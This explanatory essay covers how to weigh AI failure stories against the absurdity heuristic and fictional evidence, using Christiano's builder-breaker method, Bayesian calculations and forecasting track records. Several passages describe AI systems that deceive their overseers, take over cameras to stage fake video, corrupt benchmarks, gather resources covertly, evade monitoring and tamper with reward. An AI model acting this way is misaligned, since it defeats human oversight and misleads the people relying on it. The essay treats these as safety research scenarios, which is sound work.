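# The absurdity heuristic and fictional evidence in judging AI failure stories

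## Failure stories and what makes one plausible

A failure story is a step-by-step account of how an artificial intelligence (AI) system, or a method for controlling one, could lead to a bad outcome. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their developers intend, often rely on such stories because the systems that worry them most do not exist yet and so have had no accidents to study. Journalists, legislators and voters encounter shorter versions of the same stories.

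People who judge these stories make two opposite mistakes. Some reject a story because it sounds like science fiction. Eliezer Yudkowsky and other writers on AI risk use the term "absurdity heuristic" for the habit of treating a claim as improbable because it is unlike what one is used to. The habit often serves people well, but it becomes a mistake, called absurdity bias, when they let it override better evidence or apply it where it does not work. Other people believe a story because films and novels have made that kind of story familiar. They are relying on fictional evidence, treating invented events, such as the machine uprising in the *Terminator* films, as if they were observations about the world.

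Recognising either mistake requires some idea of what makes a failure story worth believing. One researcher who uses such stories as a working tool gives an unusually explicit answer.

### Christiano's method

An alignment proposal is a method meant to make an AI system do what its developers intend, such as a training procedure or a way of checking the system's answers. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a group that works on the theory of alignment, tests proposals by trying to tell plausible stories in which they fail, an approach he set out in 2021. He most wants to rule out what he calls egregious misalignment, where an AI strategically deceives its developers and resists their attempts to correct it. He rejects a proposal if he finds a plausible story in which it produces egregious misalignment, or in which it costs so much that developers who use it cannot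 compete with those who don't. He then looks for a better proposal.

Failure stories are attractive because thinking of one way an algorithm could fail is usually faster than finding out how it behaves in practice. A proposal that holds up across a very wide range of imagined cases also has a fair chance of working, even if nobody can foresee what future AI will look like. In 2021, Christiano guessed that he had a 25–50% chance of finding a proposal for which he could not tell a failure story.

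Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, turn the method into a game between a "builder" and a "breaker", hence the name builder-breaker method. Their running example is an imaginary vault in which an AI guards a diamond while people watch through a camera. The problem is to train the AI to tell them what it knows and the camera does not show. A round goes like this:

1. The builder proposes a way of training the AI.
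2. The breaker describes a test case in which the training might fail.
3. The builder describes the behaviour that the training should produce in that case.
4. The breaker describes a bad behaviour that the training could produce instead.
5. The builder may argue that the breaker's scenario is implausible, demand more detail, and look for inconsistencies in what comes back.

If the builder wins the argument, the breaker has to find another case. If the breaker wins, the builder needs another proposal.

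Christiano counts a story as plausible when he sees no contradiction between its events and anything he knows about the world, and he presumes a story plausible until someone shows otherwise. An obvious objection is that this standard is too low, because "The designers overlooked some circumstance, the circumstance arose, and the AI killed everyone" contradicts nothing and fits every proposal. Christiano treats such a story as a starting point. He asks what the model learned, why a model like that would have done well in training, and what about the new circumstance leads it to do harm. If the answers contradict each other, the story fails. Otherwise he stops after a limited number of questions, once he believes that some consistent way of filling in the rest exists. He concedes that deciding when to stop is a judgment call, since nobody can specify a billion parameters one at a time.

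In the vault game, the breaker may tell a strange story, but there are further limits. Christiano and colleagues require the breaker to show that the AI understood the question, gave an unambiguously wrong answer, and knew it was wrong. A story in which a thief swaps the diamond for a fake qualifies, but one in which the thief replaces its carbon atoms one by one over many years does not, because people could reasonably disagree about whether the diamond is still there. The researchers also exclude an AI that answers correctly except in 2022, when it says "banana", because they expect ordinary training techniques to prevent such arbitrary behavior.

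### Three stories

The simplest of Christiano's stories attacks a proposal to train an AI on human judgement. The AI sees the world through cameras and acts through motors. Its developers train one model to predict what the cameras will show after any given series of actions. They show people the predicted videos, ask how good each future looks, and train a second model to predict the ratings. In use, the system searches for plans whose predicted videos would earn high ratings. The proposal then fails in four steps:

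1. The predictive model comes to understand the world better than the people who rate its videos.
2. Some of the available plans gain influence over the world in ways that are obvious to the model and invisible to the raters.
3. That influence is enough to take over the cameras and feed them a convincing fiction.
4. The fiction can look much better than any future the system could actually bring about, so the search settles on a plan that covertly gathers resources and stages it.

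No step in the story requires a machine that hates people. The search picks the plan with the best-looking video, which is what its designers built it to do. Christiano thinks something like this is pretty likely eventually, though far from certain, and that it might take a long time. To test the story, he makes it more concrete. Perhaps the system changes some configuration files in a way that opens a security hole, and sends an innocent-looking email that enlists an outside attacker. Perhaps its job was to design a computing cluster, and it corrupts the benchmarks its developers use to measure the cluster's performance. He finds no contradiction in the story, so he rejects the proposal.

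An obvious fix is to have AI assistants point out consequences of a plan that the raters would have missed, as in iterated amplification and several related proposals. Christiano's story about how these proposals could fail starts with an AI that learns how the world works by searching through an enormous number of possible models of it. The model it finds predicts events that no camera shows, such as what code is running on a distant computer. The search was too complex to divide into pieces that an assistant could carry out or explain, so the assistants can't access the model's information about those events. Developers who refuse to use the model fall behind their competitors, while those who trust it end up back in the first story, with a plan that takes over the cameras from out of sight.

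The third and strangest story concerns imitative generalization, a proposal to search only among models of the world that a human can understand, and to choose one that the human finds plausible in advance and that also predicts the video well. Christiano supposes that the best predictor describes the world atom by atom and predicts the video perfectly. Adding statements about how those atoms relate to people or hacked cameras would make the model less plausible in advance without improving its predictions, so the search would leave them out. The human would then have a model that predicts the video perfectly but can't answer the question that matters.

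This story turned out to be impossible because the computer is part of the world, so it would have to run a detailed physical simulation that included itself. Christiano accepted this objection and revised the story. A real AI must reason about much of the world in rough, high-level terms, but those terms could still be finer-grained than human ones, or simply alien, in which case the same difficulty would return. He thought the revised version could probably happen.

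Christiano includes the atom story partly to show how far he is willing to stretch plausibility. Fully concrete and realistic stories are extremely hard to tell, so he expects a story to feel stranger as it gains detail. He accepts the strangeness until the story contradicts some clear assumption about reality, and then he wants to know exactly which assumption and why it means the story doesn't count against the proposal. The objection "that computer would have to simulate itself" identified such a contradiction and ruled out the first version of the story. "That sounds bizarre" doesn't identify one, so a builder can't use it. Added detail also makes the exact version told less probable, but Christiano only needs some version to be possible.

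### Possible and probable

Many people object that real neural networks do not learn anything as tidy as a simulation of physics. Christiano replies that a messy system will still do some simple reasoning along with much else, and that he knows of no proposal that works because a model is messy. Christiano and colleagues go further and assume that the AI guarding the diamond reasons with a Bayes net, a diagram of causes and effects with probabilities attached. They admit that a real AI would not be so neat, but they require the training to work even if an AI did reason this way, "regardless of how likely that is".

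That is a sound argument about what is possible. The number 9 disproves the claim that every odd number above 1 is prime, no matter how often 9 comes up. In the same way, an invented case can disprove the claim that a proposal works in every plausible situation. It cannot show that the failure is probable, because a writer who makes up the conditions of a story learns nothing about how often those conditions hold. The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, a call for outside solutions to the vault problem, acknowledges that the failures in question may or may not come up in practice.

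Buck Shlegeris argues in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021) that whether the mere possibility of a failure is enough to worry about depends on what selects the outcome. Suppose an AI with bad aims proposes actions and ten clever people check them for hidden traps. The AI is searching for actions the checkers will miss, so even one such action in a trillion possible actions is a serious problem. By contrast, the procedure that trains a neural network does not search for treacherous networks. If they are rare among the networks it could produce, that rarity protects the developers, and if half of the possible networks are safe, the developers have a 50% chance of getting a safe one.

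The charge that a scenario is far-fetched calls for different answers in different cases. Against an adversary, the right reply is that the action is weird, but something is looking for weird actions. Where selection is closer to chance, the two sides have to argue about how common the bad cases are. Cryptographers have a third answer. They assume an eavesdropper reads every message, though they don't believe one usually exists, because a code that is secure under this assumption also works in easier conditions. *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* also mentions a terrorist who joins the people labelling an AI's training data and poisons it. Shlegeris does not find this very likely, but he thinks there are probably a hundred scenarios about as plausible. If each had a 1% chance and they were independent, the chance of at least one happening would be about 63%.

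Even specialists disagree about which cases to count. Christiano called egregious misalignment an extreme and somewhat strange way to fail. Some of his readers objected that it is the normal result of optimising hard for almost any goal. Another pointed out that most physically possible bridges would collapse, yet bets that the bridges engineers actually finish will stand would reliably win. Someone replied that nobody yet knows how to sketch the AI equivalent of a bridge that stands.

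A writer can at least say how a failure story compares with what he expects, as Christiano does in *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021). In the story, AI systems take over factories, finance and defence until people can judge them only by results. People respond to each fraud or faked report with more sensors and audits, which other AI systems build, and eventually the whole monitoring system fails without any report showing it. Christiano says at the start that alignment is harder in this story than he expects, society more competent and the outcome worse, and he places it at perhaps the 10th to 20th percentile on each count. These percentiles describe how the story's assumptions compare with his expectations, not how likely the story is to happen. He also lists variants and notes that some other researchers would find this failure very implausible.

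In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano gives a more recent estimate for a whole class of failures. He guesses that there is a 20–30% chance that existing methods of alignment and control break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. He sees no conceptually surprising difference between a model that tries to hack into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get reward and one that would try to take over the US government, except that the second has to be smarter. This is still an extrapolation, and a reader may doubt it, but by then he could start from something AI systems had done and not only from invented cases.

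### Two errors and one rule

People can misjudge a failure story by dismissing one that describes a real danger (wrongful rejection) or believing one that doesn't (wrongful acceptance). In the builder-breaker method, wrongful rejection leads them to keep a flawed proposal, and wrongful acceptance leads them to discard a good one.

Trying to avoid wrongly rejecting failure stories can easily lead to wrongly accepting more of them, and vice versa. A reviewer might judge 100 stories, 20 of which describe real dangers, by how outlandish each one feels. With a strict standard, she accepts 8 of the 20 real ones and 8 of the other 80. Told to be more open-minded, she relaxes her standard and accepts 16 of the real ones and 40 of the others. Her wrongful rejections fall from 12 to 4, but her wrongful acceptances rise from 8 to 40, and she is no better at telling the stories apart. To reduce both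 errors at once, she needs better evidence than how outlandish a story feels.

Bayes' rule gives the weight that a piece of evidence deserves. In its odds form it reads:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds on a claim before an observation, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. The likelihood ratio is how probable the observation is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false.

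Suppose the prior probability that a certain AI will tamper with its sensors once it is in use is 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. In a test, the AI edits the file that records its score. If 60% of AIs that would later tamper with their sensors do this, compared with 20% of those that would not, the likelihood ratio is 3. The posterior odds are then 3 to 9, a probability of 25%.

Now someone remarks that the story sounds like a film. If true and false claims about AI sound like films equally often, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 25%. If false claims sound like films one and a half times as often as true ones, the probability drops to about 18%. A listener who drops to one in a thousand is reasoning as though false claims sounded like films 333 times as often as true ones. A listener who has seen the film and jumps to 75% is reasoning as though true claims sounded like films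 nine times as often as false ones.

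## How resemblance to science fiction gets a claim dismissed

Few people who say an AI failure story sounds like science fiction have worked out how often true and false stories sound that way. More likely, the story reminded them of a film but of nothing in the news, so they judged it improbable. Psychologists have studied this way of judging since the 1970s.

### Judging by likeness

*Subjective Probability* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1972) describes how people judge an event's probability by how closely it resembles the group or process it would have come from, and calls this representativeness. *Judgment under uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) gives the example of Steve, whose neighbour describes him as shy, helpful and tidy, with a passion for detail. People tend to guess that Steve is a librarian because he resembles one, overlooking that there are many more farmers than librarians.

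In one of Kahneman and Tversky's experiments, people read short personality sketches supposedly drawn at random from a set describing 100 engineers and lawyers. One group heard that there were 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and the other heard the reverse. By Bayes' rule, the first group's odds that a sketch described an engineer should have been (0.7/0.3)², or about 5.4, times the second group's, but the two groups gave essentially the same answers. When they had no sketch, they used the proportions correctly. But when they read about Dick, a married man of 30 with high ability and no hint of an occupation, both groups put the chance that he was an engineer at 50%. An uninformative description was enough to make them ignore the proportions. Thinking that a story sounds like a film may similarly make listeners ignore whatever they know about how often software does things its makers did not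 intend.

*Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias* (Yudkowsky, 2007) describes the absurdity heuristic as the mirror image of representativeness. It makes people doubt an egg that unscrambles itself or a machine that thinks. Yudkowsky suspects that people are especially sensitive to absurdity when it would ruin a plan or reveal a swindle. A man who says he saw a little blue man in the street is merely odd, but he is a crook if he asks for your wallet and promises that a little blue man will bring you a pot of gold in return. Yudkowsky was thinking of how violently people object to forecasts about technology. His suggestion is a guess, not an experimental result, but it would fit the reception of AI failure stories, which often come with a request for money or new laws.

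The heuristic is useful because most strange claims are false. It also protects people who can't tell a good argument from a clever bad one. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, the blogger Scott Alexander describes a woman who refuses to believe whatever sounds weird, because any politician or swindler could argue her into anything. He thinks she is right to refuse, though he takes the risk from AI seriously himself.

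### When appearances mislead

Yudkowsky names three circumstances in which the absurdity heuristic becomes a bias. One is when people know the underlying laws but still go by appearances. Most objects fall, so a rising balloon looks absurd, but anyone who can calculate the lift of helium should trust the calculation. In 1913, Lee de Forest was accused of fraud for selling shares in a radio company. His accusers cited his "absurd" statements that people could soon send the human voice across the Atlantic.

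Christiano's story about the hacked cameras contains a step of this kind. A thorough search for the best-looking video would choose a fake one if such a plan were available, even though it sounds ridiculous that a machine would stage a video for its owners. But no law as firm as the one that lifts the balloon determines whether real systems will search that thoroughly or find such a plan.

People also go wrong when they let appearances override abstract evidence, such as statistics. Yudkowsky's example is the finding, as he reads the studies, that extra spending on medicine has no net effect. People reject it because everyone knows that medicine cures. A similar belief about AI is that a program only does what its programmers tell it to do. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports recent cases of AI agents acting autonomously and maliciously, while noting that experts generally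 agree today's chatbots are not plotting to end the world. Someone who dismisses the incident reports because "software doesn't do that" is letting a general belief about software override observations of how it behaved.

Finally, the heuristic fails when the familiar pattern ends before the forecast period does. Yudkowsky thinks fifty years is usually enough to make the future look absurd. Most people's sense of what computers do comes from machines that could not plan, so it is a poor guide for judging a story about machines that can. Even specialists make this mistake. Yann LeCun, later Meta's chief AI scientist, proposed in the 1980s that artificial neural networks could imitate the human brain. According to TIME's *Yann LeCun*, people mocked his ideas as fantastical for decades before those ideas became the basis of today's AI.

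Physical laws still limit what can happen. Yudkowsky points out that no event of the 20th century, however absurd it would have seemed in the 19th, is known to have violated conservation of energy. As in Christiano's method, a story is doubtful if it contradicts a well-tested law, but not necessarily if it only looks strange.

Yudkowsky goes further, writing that over the last few centuries, people who cried "Absurd!" about the future did worse than if they had said "I don't know". One reader objected that he was remembering the absurd predictions that came true and forgetting the rest. We would need the historical record to know how often such predictions come true, but we can calculate how often they would have to for his claim to hold. Suppose we score each forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened. Someone who gives every absurd-sounding claim a 1%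 chance will score worse than someone who always says 50% if more than about 15% of the claims come true. If the first person gives each claim a 0.1% chance instead, the threshold drops to about 10%. So Yudkowsky could be right even if most absurd-sounding predictions failed, as long as people were far too confident in dismissing them.

### Where to stop arguing

Alexander ran into a difficulty with this advice after he mocked Neom, a Saudi plan for a building as tall as One World Trade Center and as long as Ireland. When a reader raised concerns, he asked himself whether he had fallen for the absurdity bias. In his reply, *Absurdity Bias, Neom Edition*, he says that every argument eventually ends with its author dismissing something as absurd.

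If he calculates that Neom would cost ten times its budget, he is assuming that the Saudis can't build ten times more cheaply than anyone else. He could check this against the cost of other Saudi projects, but then he would be assuming that Saudi Arabia has no secret construction technology. Any argument against such technology would have its own premises, so at some point he has to trust his sense of what is too silly to consider. Yudkowsky's three circumstances help when somebody else supplies facts that contradict this sense, but they don't tell a person thinking alone when to stop looking for such facts. Christiano likewise has to decide when a failure story has survived enough questions.

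When Alexander writes for others, he stops at the first level of argument his readers accept. None of them thought Neom was a good idea, so "that's absurd" was enough. He thinks it is wrong to dismiss an idea this way when people disagree about it. When he was young, he read a book defending extrasensory perception and looked for rebuttals, but found only sceptics who laughed at it. Informed people disagree about AI failure stories too, so laughing at them is just as unhelpful.

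For private thinking, he offers what he calls parts of a mediocre answer:

- Make predictions and keep score. If things you give a 1% chance happen a third of the time, you are dismissing claims too early.
- Look again when someone you trust asks you to and brings facts.
- Every so often, investigate something you are already sure of.
- Ask why the claim came to your attention at all.

It is hard to keep score on predictions of human extinction, though a listener can practise on shorter-term forecasts about AI. Asking where a claim came from is more promising. If you wonder for no reason whether a random number between one and a million will be 282,058, you can dismiss the idea at once. But the Saudi government claims that Neom is possible, so a sceptic has to explain why a government would waste $500 billion. Alexander explains it by saying that the king is a megalomaniac and people are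 afraid to disagree with him. He admits that this is very close to explaining away one's opponents by their psychology, a practice he hates.

Someone who dismisses AI failure stories as absurd must likewise explain why some of the field's leading researchers have publicly called extinction from AI a serious risk. They may have a financial interest in saying so, or films may have influenced them too much. These explanations could be right, but she has to argue for them.

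### What people mean by "science fiction"

"That's science fiction" can mean that the storyteller has left out the mechanism, as when a computer wakes up and then everyone is dead. This is a good objection, and the storyteller should either supply the missing steps or drop the story. Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* starts from what it calls a "popular sci-fi cliché", in which AI goes rogue and kills everyone, then asks whether this could truly happen and concludes that it wouldn't be that easy. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) makes a related complaint, that no evidence could count against such stories. Its writers have a stake in the question, since they published the essay on the website of their company, Mechanize, in reply to critics who say its work will destroy the world. Their charge still deserves an answer, and a storyteller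 can give one by naming an observation that would count against the story.

The phrase can also mean that the source is unreliable. Fortune (2026) reported that in May 2026 LeCun advised people not to listen to AI companies' chief executives, because they have "a vested interest" in making their products seem powerful. He was talking about predictions of mass unemployment, but people make the same charge about predictions of extinction. A vested interest is a reason to give less weight to an executive's word, but not to ignore an argument that the listener can check.

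Critics sometimes complain that people who fear AI got the idea from films. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, an essay responding to a May 2023 statement on extinction risk, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues begin by calling the danger "a well-known Hollywood plotline". They suggest that the plotline helps explain the "frenzy of concern" that followed the release of ChatGPT. Perhaps it does, but people can learn true things from films, such as that the *Titanic* hit an iceberg. The essay's main objection is that worrying about extinction in the distant future may keep people from dealing with the harm AI does now. That is an argument about priorities, and it could be correct even if the danger were real.

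And sometimes the phrase only means that the claim would be embarrassing to believe, which is a fact about the listener's social life.

AI researchers who have ridiculed these fears in public have usually added better reasons. In *The case against killer robots*, an interview that Robohub listed in February 2015, Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese web company Baidu, said that he didn't work on preventing evil AI for the same reason that he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. He accepted that some AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, but didn't think he could work on the problem productively so far ahead. In March 2016, according to Fortune (2016), he repeated the comparison and said that robots weren't even close to being capable of turning evil. He didn't object to other people setting up committees on the subject, as long as he didn't have to join one. In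 *Is AI an existential threat to humanity?*, he added that AI was still very limited and that nearly all of its economic value came from supervised learning, in which a system is trained on examples paired with the right answers.

Ng said that the danger was far away, not that it was impossible, and his evidence was the state of AI at the time. Anyone who repeats his Mars comparison in 2026 should check whether that evidence still holds.

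LeCun has been harsher, calling the idea of an existential threat "preposterously ridiculous" in June 2023 (Taylor 2023). He told the BBC that people who expect AI to take over the world are projecting human nature onto machines (Digital Trends). He told the *Financial Times* that such fears owed more to science fiction than to reality, that intelligence has nothing to do with a desire to dominate, and that developers could give AI systems "moral character". The blog post *AI, domination, and moral character* finds the point about domination reasonable but the point about character laughable, given how easily people get around chatbots' safeguards. In October 2024, LeCun told the *Wall Street Journal* that the threat was "complete B.S." (TechSpot). Digital Watch also reports his view that researchers should first build something smarter than a house cat.

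The remark about projection is a sound argument against any story in which a machine seizes power because people in its position would want to. It doesn't apply to Christiano's camera story, which doesn't depend on that motive. The remark about the house cat, like Ng's about Mars, concerns timing.

People who believe AI is dangerous also compare it to science fiction. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from the AI company Anthropic, told Fox News that the technology was "basically out of science fiction", and he meant it as a warning. The Daily Wire quoted him in an opinion piece that called such fears hysteria.

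### How much the likeness is worth

Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of AI failure stories describe real dangers, and that 90% of these true stories and 95% of the false ones resemble some work of fiction. The likelihood ratio is 0.90/0.95, or about 0.95, so noticing that a story resembles fiction should lower its probability of being true only from 10% to 9.5%. If only 30% of the true stories resemble fiction, the ratio is 0.30/0.95, or about 0.32, and the probability falls to 3.4%. Resemblance to science fiction is therefore a strong reason to doubt a story only if true stories resemble fiction much less often than false ones do.

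The share of real AI failures that resemble science fiction could be high, because novelists and screenwriters have spent decades inventing machines that lie, rebel or obey too literally, and almost any account of AI going wrong will resemble something they wrote. It could also be lower, because writers choose plots for their drama and real failures may be dull.

A listener who prefers the lower figure must also raise the probability of stories that resemble no fiction. If 70% of true stories and 5% of false ones resemble no fiction, such a story has a likelihood ratio of 14, and its probability should rise from 10% to 61%. So a listener who marks a story down to 3.4% because it reminds her of a film should think an equally detailed story that resembles no fiction is more likely true than not. If she doesn't, she should reconsider her rates. If instead 90% of true stories and 95% of false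 ones resemble fiction, the probability of a story that doesn't would rise only to 18%.

She would do better to say which part of the story sounds like fiction. She might point to the machine's hatred of its makers, a detail that might appear in 5% of true stories and 20% of false ones. The ratio is then 0.25, and the probability of a story that depends on the hatred drops to 2.7%. This is a larger penalty than before, but the storyteller can respond to it. If the rest of the story works just as well without the hatred, he can answer the objection by removing it.

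A reader judging an AI failure story also has to avoid counting the same fault twice. False stories may resemble films mainly because they lack a mechanism. If she has already marked a story down for having no mechanism, its resemblance to films gives her little reason to mark it down again.

### Foolish believers and embarrassing beliefs

Some people reject a claim because of who believes it. Yudkowsky argued against this in *Reversed Stupidity Is Not Intelligence*, a 2011 article for the Cato Institute, an American think tank. In a passage that Econlib (2011) reprinted, he notes that many embarrassing people believe in flying saucers. Flying saucer cults would be evidence against aliens only if they were less likely to exist in a world with aliens, perhaps because the aliens suppressed them. In the same way, excitable fans of the *Terminator* films would exist whether or not AI was dangerous.

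An Econlib reader replied that the cultists do matter, because they make reports of sightings less trustworthy. *Reversed stupidity sometimes provides useful information*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, illustrates this with two Mormon archaeologists. One says she has found evidence that Native Americans descend from ancient Israelites, and the other that Zulus descend from Australian Aborigines. Both claims sound crazy, but the Zulu claim deserves more attention, because Mormons already have a religious reason to believe the Israelite claim. A known bias can make someone's testimony worthless as evidence, but it can't make the claim less probable than it was before she spoke.

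The same holds for a failure story with a 10% prior. If a careful engineer would vouch for it 60% of the time when it is true and 2% of the time when it is false, her word raises the probability to 77%. The word of a film fan, who might vouch for it 60% of the time when it is true and 50% when it is false, raises it to about 12%, and a hundred more fans who got the idea from the same film add very little. Readers of the LessWrong post noted some exceptions. If a speaker is wrong more often than right, his support does count against a claim. And if a large group has every reason to look for evidence and finds hardly any, the evidence probably isn't there. The second exception matters for AI because people who fear it have been looking for signs of danger for years, and whether they have found many or few should affect how likely we think the danger is.

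Association with disreputable people or ideas still hurts a claim's reputation. The journalist John Horgan introduced his Scientific American interview, *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, by saying that smart people who believe preposterous things astonish him. His examples were Yudkowsky and a geneticist who believes that Jesus rose from the dead. In *Three things that I should've gotten around to years ago*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson complained of a surprisingly common argument that the ideas of Yudkowsky's circle must be wrong because so many of its members are privileged, socially awkward white male nerds. Aaronson had been debating those ideas for years and wanted better objections to them.

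Embarrassment also makes it hard to change one's mind. In *How to Not Lose an Argument*, Alexander, an atheist, describes dreaming that God had come down to Earth. His first thought on waking was that he could never show his face in public again, because his religious friends would be secretly laughing at him. An expert who has spent years calling a danger ridiculous has a similar reason not to reconsider it.

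*Facing AI extinction*, a 2023 *New Scientist* article by an AI researcher, suggests that something like this happened to the whole field. The researcher had assumed that his colleagues had good reasons not to worry about extinction. After ten years among them, he concluded that their reasons were mainly cultural and historical. Several waves of hype had come to nothing, and by 2012 most researchers had stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded in replicating human intelligence. When outsiders raised the question, researchers were too quick to dismiss them as ignorant and their worries as science fiction. This is one person's impression, but if it is right, the silence of AI researchers in those years was weak evidence that there was nothing to fear, since a worried researcher had good reason to keep quiet.

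Speaking up seems to have become easier since then. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Coxon's resignation post, which accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives", drew more than 110 million views, and that lawmakers and investors were now asking about the odds of extinction. As the view becomes easier to express, more people will express it, including many who are only repeating what they have heard, so each additional person who expresses it should count for less.

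## How often strange predictions have come true

Yudkowsky claims in *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias* that crying "Absurd!" has done worse than saying "I don't know", but he gives no tally of predictions to support this. "I don't know" here means giving every possible outcome the same probability (maximum entropy), which is 50% each way for a yes-or-no question.

The reader who objected that he was remembering only the hits also doubted that the sceptics of 1900 had done so badly across all the predictions made at the time. Another reader quoted Carl Sagan's remark that people laughed at Columbus and the Wright brothers, but they also laughed at Bozo the Clown. To test the claim, someone would have to list predictions, including the forgotten ones, and count how many came true.

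A reader who came back to the post years later pointed out that "absurd" can mean either that a claim looks implausible on the surface or that its probability is tiny, say below 1%. If surface implausibility were worthless as evidence, it would be a mistake to let it lower an estimate even slightly, and he strongly doubted that. But he agreed that surface implausibility alone can never justify a tiny probability for a prediction about the distant future.

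### The price of saying 1%

The logarithmic score shows how much a confident dismissal costs. A forecaster's loss on each claim is −ln(q), where q is the probability he gave to what actually happened. If he gives every claim the same probability p, and a fraction f of the claims come true, his average loss is

−[f ln p + (1 − f) ln(1 − p)]

Log loss is measured in nats, and lower is better. Suppose 10% of absurd-sounding claims come true. A dismissive forecaster who gives each a 1% chance loses 4.61 nats on every claim that comes true and 0.01 on every one that doesn't, for an average of 0.47. Someone who says 10% does better, averaging 0.33, and someone who always says 50%, meaning "I don't know", does worse, averaging 0.69. As one of Yudkowsky's readers explained, the dismissive forecaster's estimate is ten times too low on the one claim in ten that comes true, and he gains very little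 on the other nine.

| Share of claims that come true | Loss at 1% | Loss at 10% | Loss at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| 15% | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.69 |
| 40% | 1.85 | 0.98 | 0.69 |

Under logarithmic scoring, a forecaster who gives every claim a 10% chance scores better than one who says "I don't know" (50%) as long as fewer than about 27% of the claims come true. For a forecaster who gives every claim a 1% chance, the threshold is about 15%.

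These thresholds depend on how many outcomes the question has. With three outcomes, "I don't know" means giving each a one-in-three chance. Giving one of them 1% instead is worse if such outcomes happen more than about 10% of the time. People who claim that ignorance beats scepticism should therefore explain how they divided up the possibilities.

### Forecasts that somebody checked

The best-known record of expert forecasts, which covers politics and economics, comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). In a project that ran for almost 20 years, he asked experts to rate three possible outcomes of each question from 0 to 10. One question might be whether a government would lose, keep or strengthen its position at the next election. He analysed 82,361 predictions by 284 experts, according to a review of his later book, *Superforecasting*. *The Peculiar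 Blindness of Experts* (2019) reports that 15% of the events the experts called impossible or nearly impossible happened, while more than a quarter of the events they called sure things did not.

That 15% is almost exactly the break-even rate for a yes-or-no question and above the rate for a question with three outcomes. If the experts meant 1%, they would have done better to admit that they didn't know. But we can't tell what they meant, because they answered on a scale from 0 to 10. An expert who thought an event had a 4% chance and one who thought it had a one-in-a-million chance would both have written 0. Slow economic growth and lost elections also aren't absurd in Yudkowsky's sense. According to *Long range subjective probability*, which reuses some of Tetlock's old questions, reviewers often exaggerated how poorly his experts did.

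*The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* describes a test of past predictions about technology that Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, commissioned from a group called Arb Research in 2022. Karnofsky had a reason to hope that past futurists had done well, because he was arguing that advanced AI could make this the most important century for humanity, and critics had replied that nobody can predict that far ahead. He chose the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein for the test because they were famous for their stories and not for being right.

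Arb collected about a third of the writers' nonfiction and took predictions only from that. Its scorers marked each prediction right, wrong or ambiguous, and rated its difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (prescient, with no trend to go on). Below, "difficult" means a rating of 4 or 5. Most predictions had no date, so Arb usually gave them the average time horizon of the same writer's dated ones. The figures below cover predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead and leave out the ambiguous ones.

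| Writer | All predictions right | Difficult predictions right |
|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 of 52 (44%) | 10 of 21 (48%) |
| Clarke | 129 of 277 (47%) | 14 of 24 (58%) |
| Heinlein | 19 of 60 (32%) | 1 of 17 (6%) |
| Together | 171 of 389 (44%) | 25 of 62 (40%) |

A sceptic who gave each of the 62 difficult predictions a 1% chance of coming true would have had an average log loss of 1.86 nats, far worse than the 0.69 from giving each a 50% chance. On Heinlein's predictions alone, the sceptic's average loss would have been 0.28 nats, much better than 0.69.

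The same figures give a rough likelihood ratio for difficulty. Of the 171 predictions that came true, 25 were difficult, compared with 37 of the 218 that failed. The ratio is 0.86, so learning that a prediction was difficult should hardly have changed anyone's mind about whether it would come true. But the ratio is 0.13 for Heinlein alone, which makes difficulty a bad sign in his predictions, and about 1.3 for Asimov and Clarke together, which makes it, if anything, a slightly good sign in theirs. A reader in 1965 would have needed to know which kind of writer he was reading, and he could not have learned that from the difficulty of the predictions.

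Karnofsky concludes that the three did about as well as a reasonably thoughtful person might be expected to, though he admits that there is no clear benchmark and that others could read the results differently. A stricter grader could count all the near misses and ambiguous predictions, which share a category, as failures. By that standard, 25 of 74 difficult predictions came true, or 34%. She might also reject hits that were vague or dull. Karnofsky found many of Clarke's predictions hard to interpret, and says that a lot of the correct ones amounted to saying that progress wouldn't be too exciting. To get the rate below 15%, she would have to reject 14 of the 25 hits.

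A bigger problem is that a prediction can be difficult without seeming absurd. In 1964 Asimov predicted that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, though a manned expedition would be in the works. Arb's scorers rated this as difficult, but it wouldn't have seemed absurd at the time. They also made their ratings decades later, when they could know what had happened, and it is hard to call a prediction "prescient" without knowing that it came true.

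People who believed bold predictions have often been wrong too. In 1967, the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by 2000. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight experts grade the list on a five-point scale from "Bingo" to "What?". About 45% of the forecasts received an average grade of "Okay" or better, which Albright counted as accurate.

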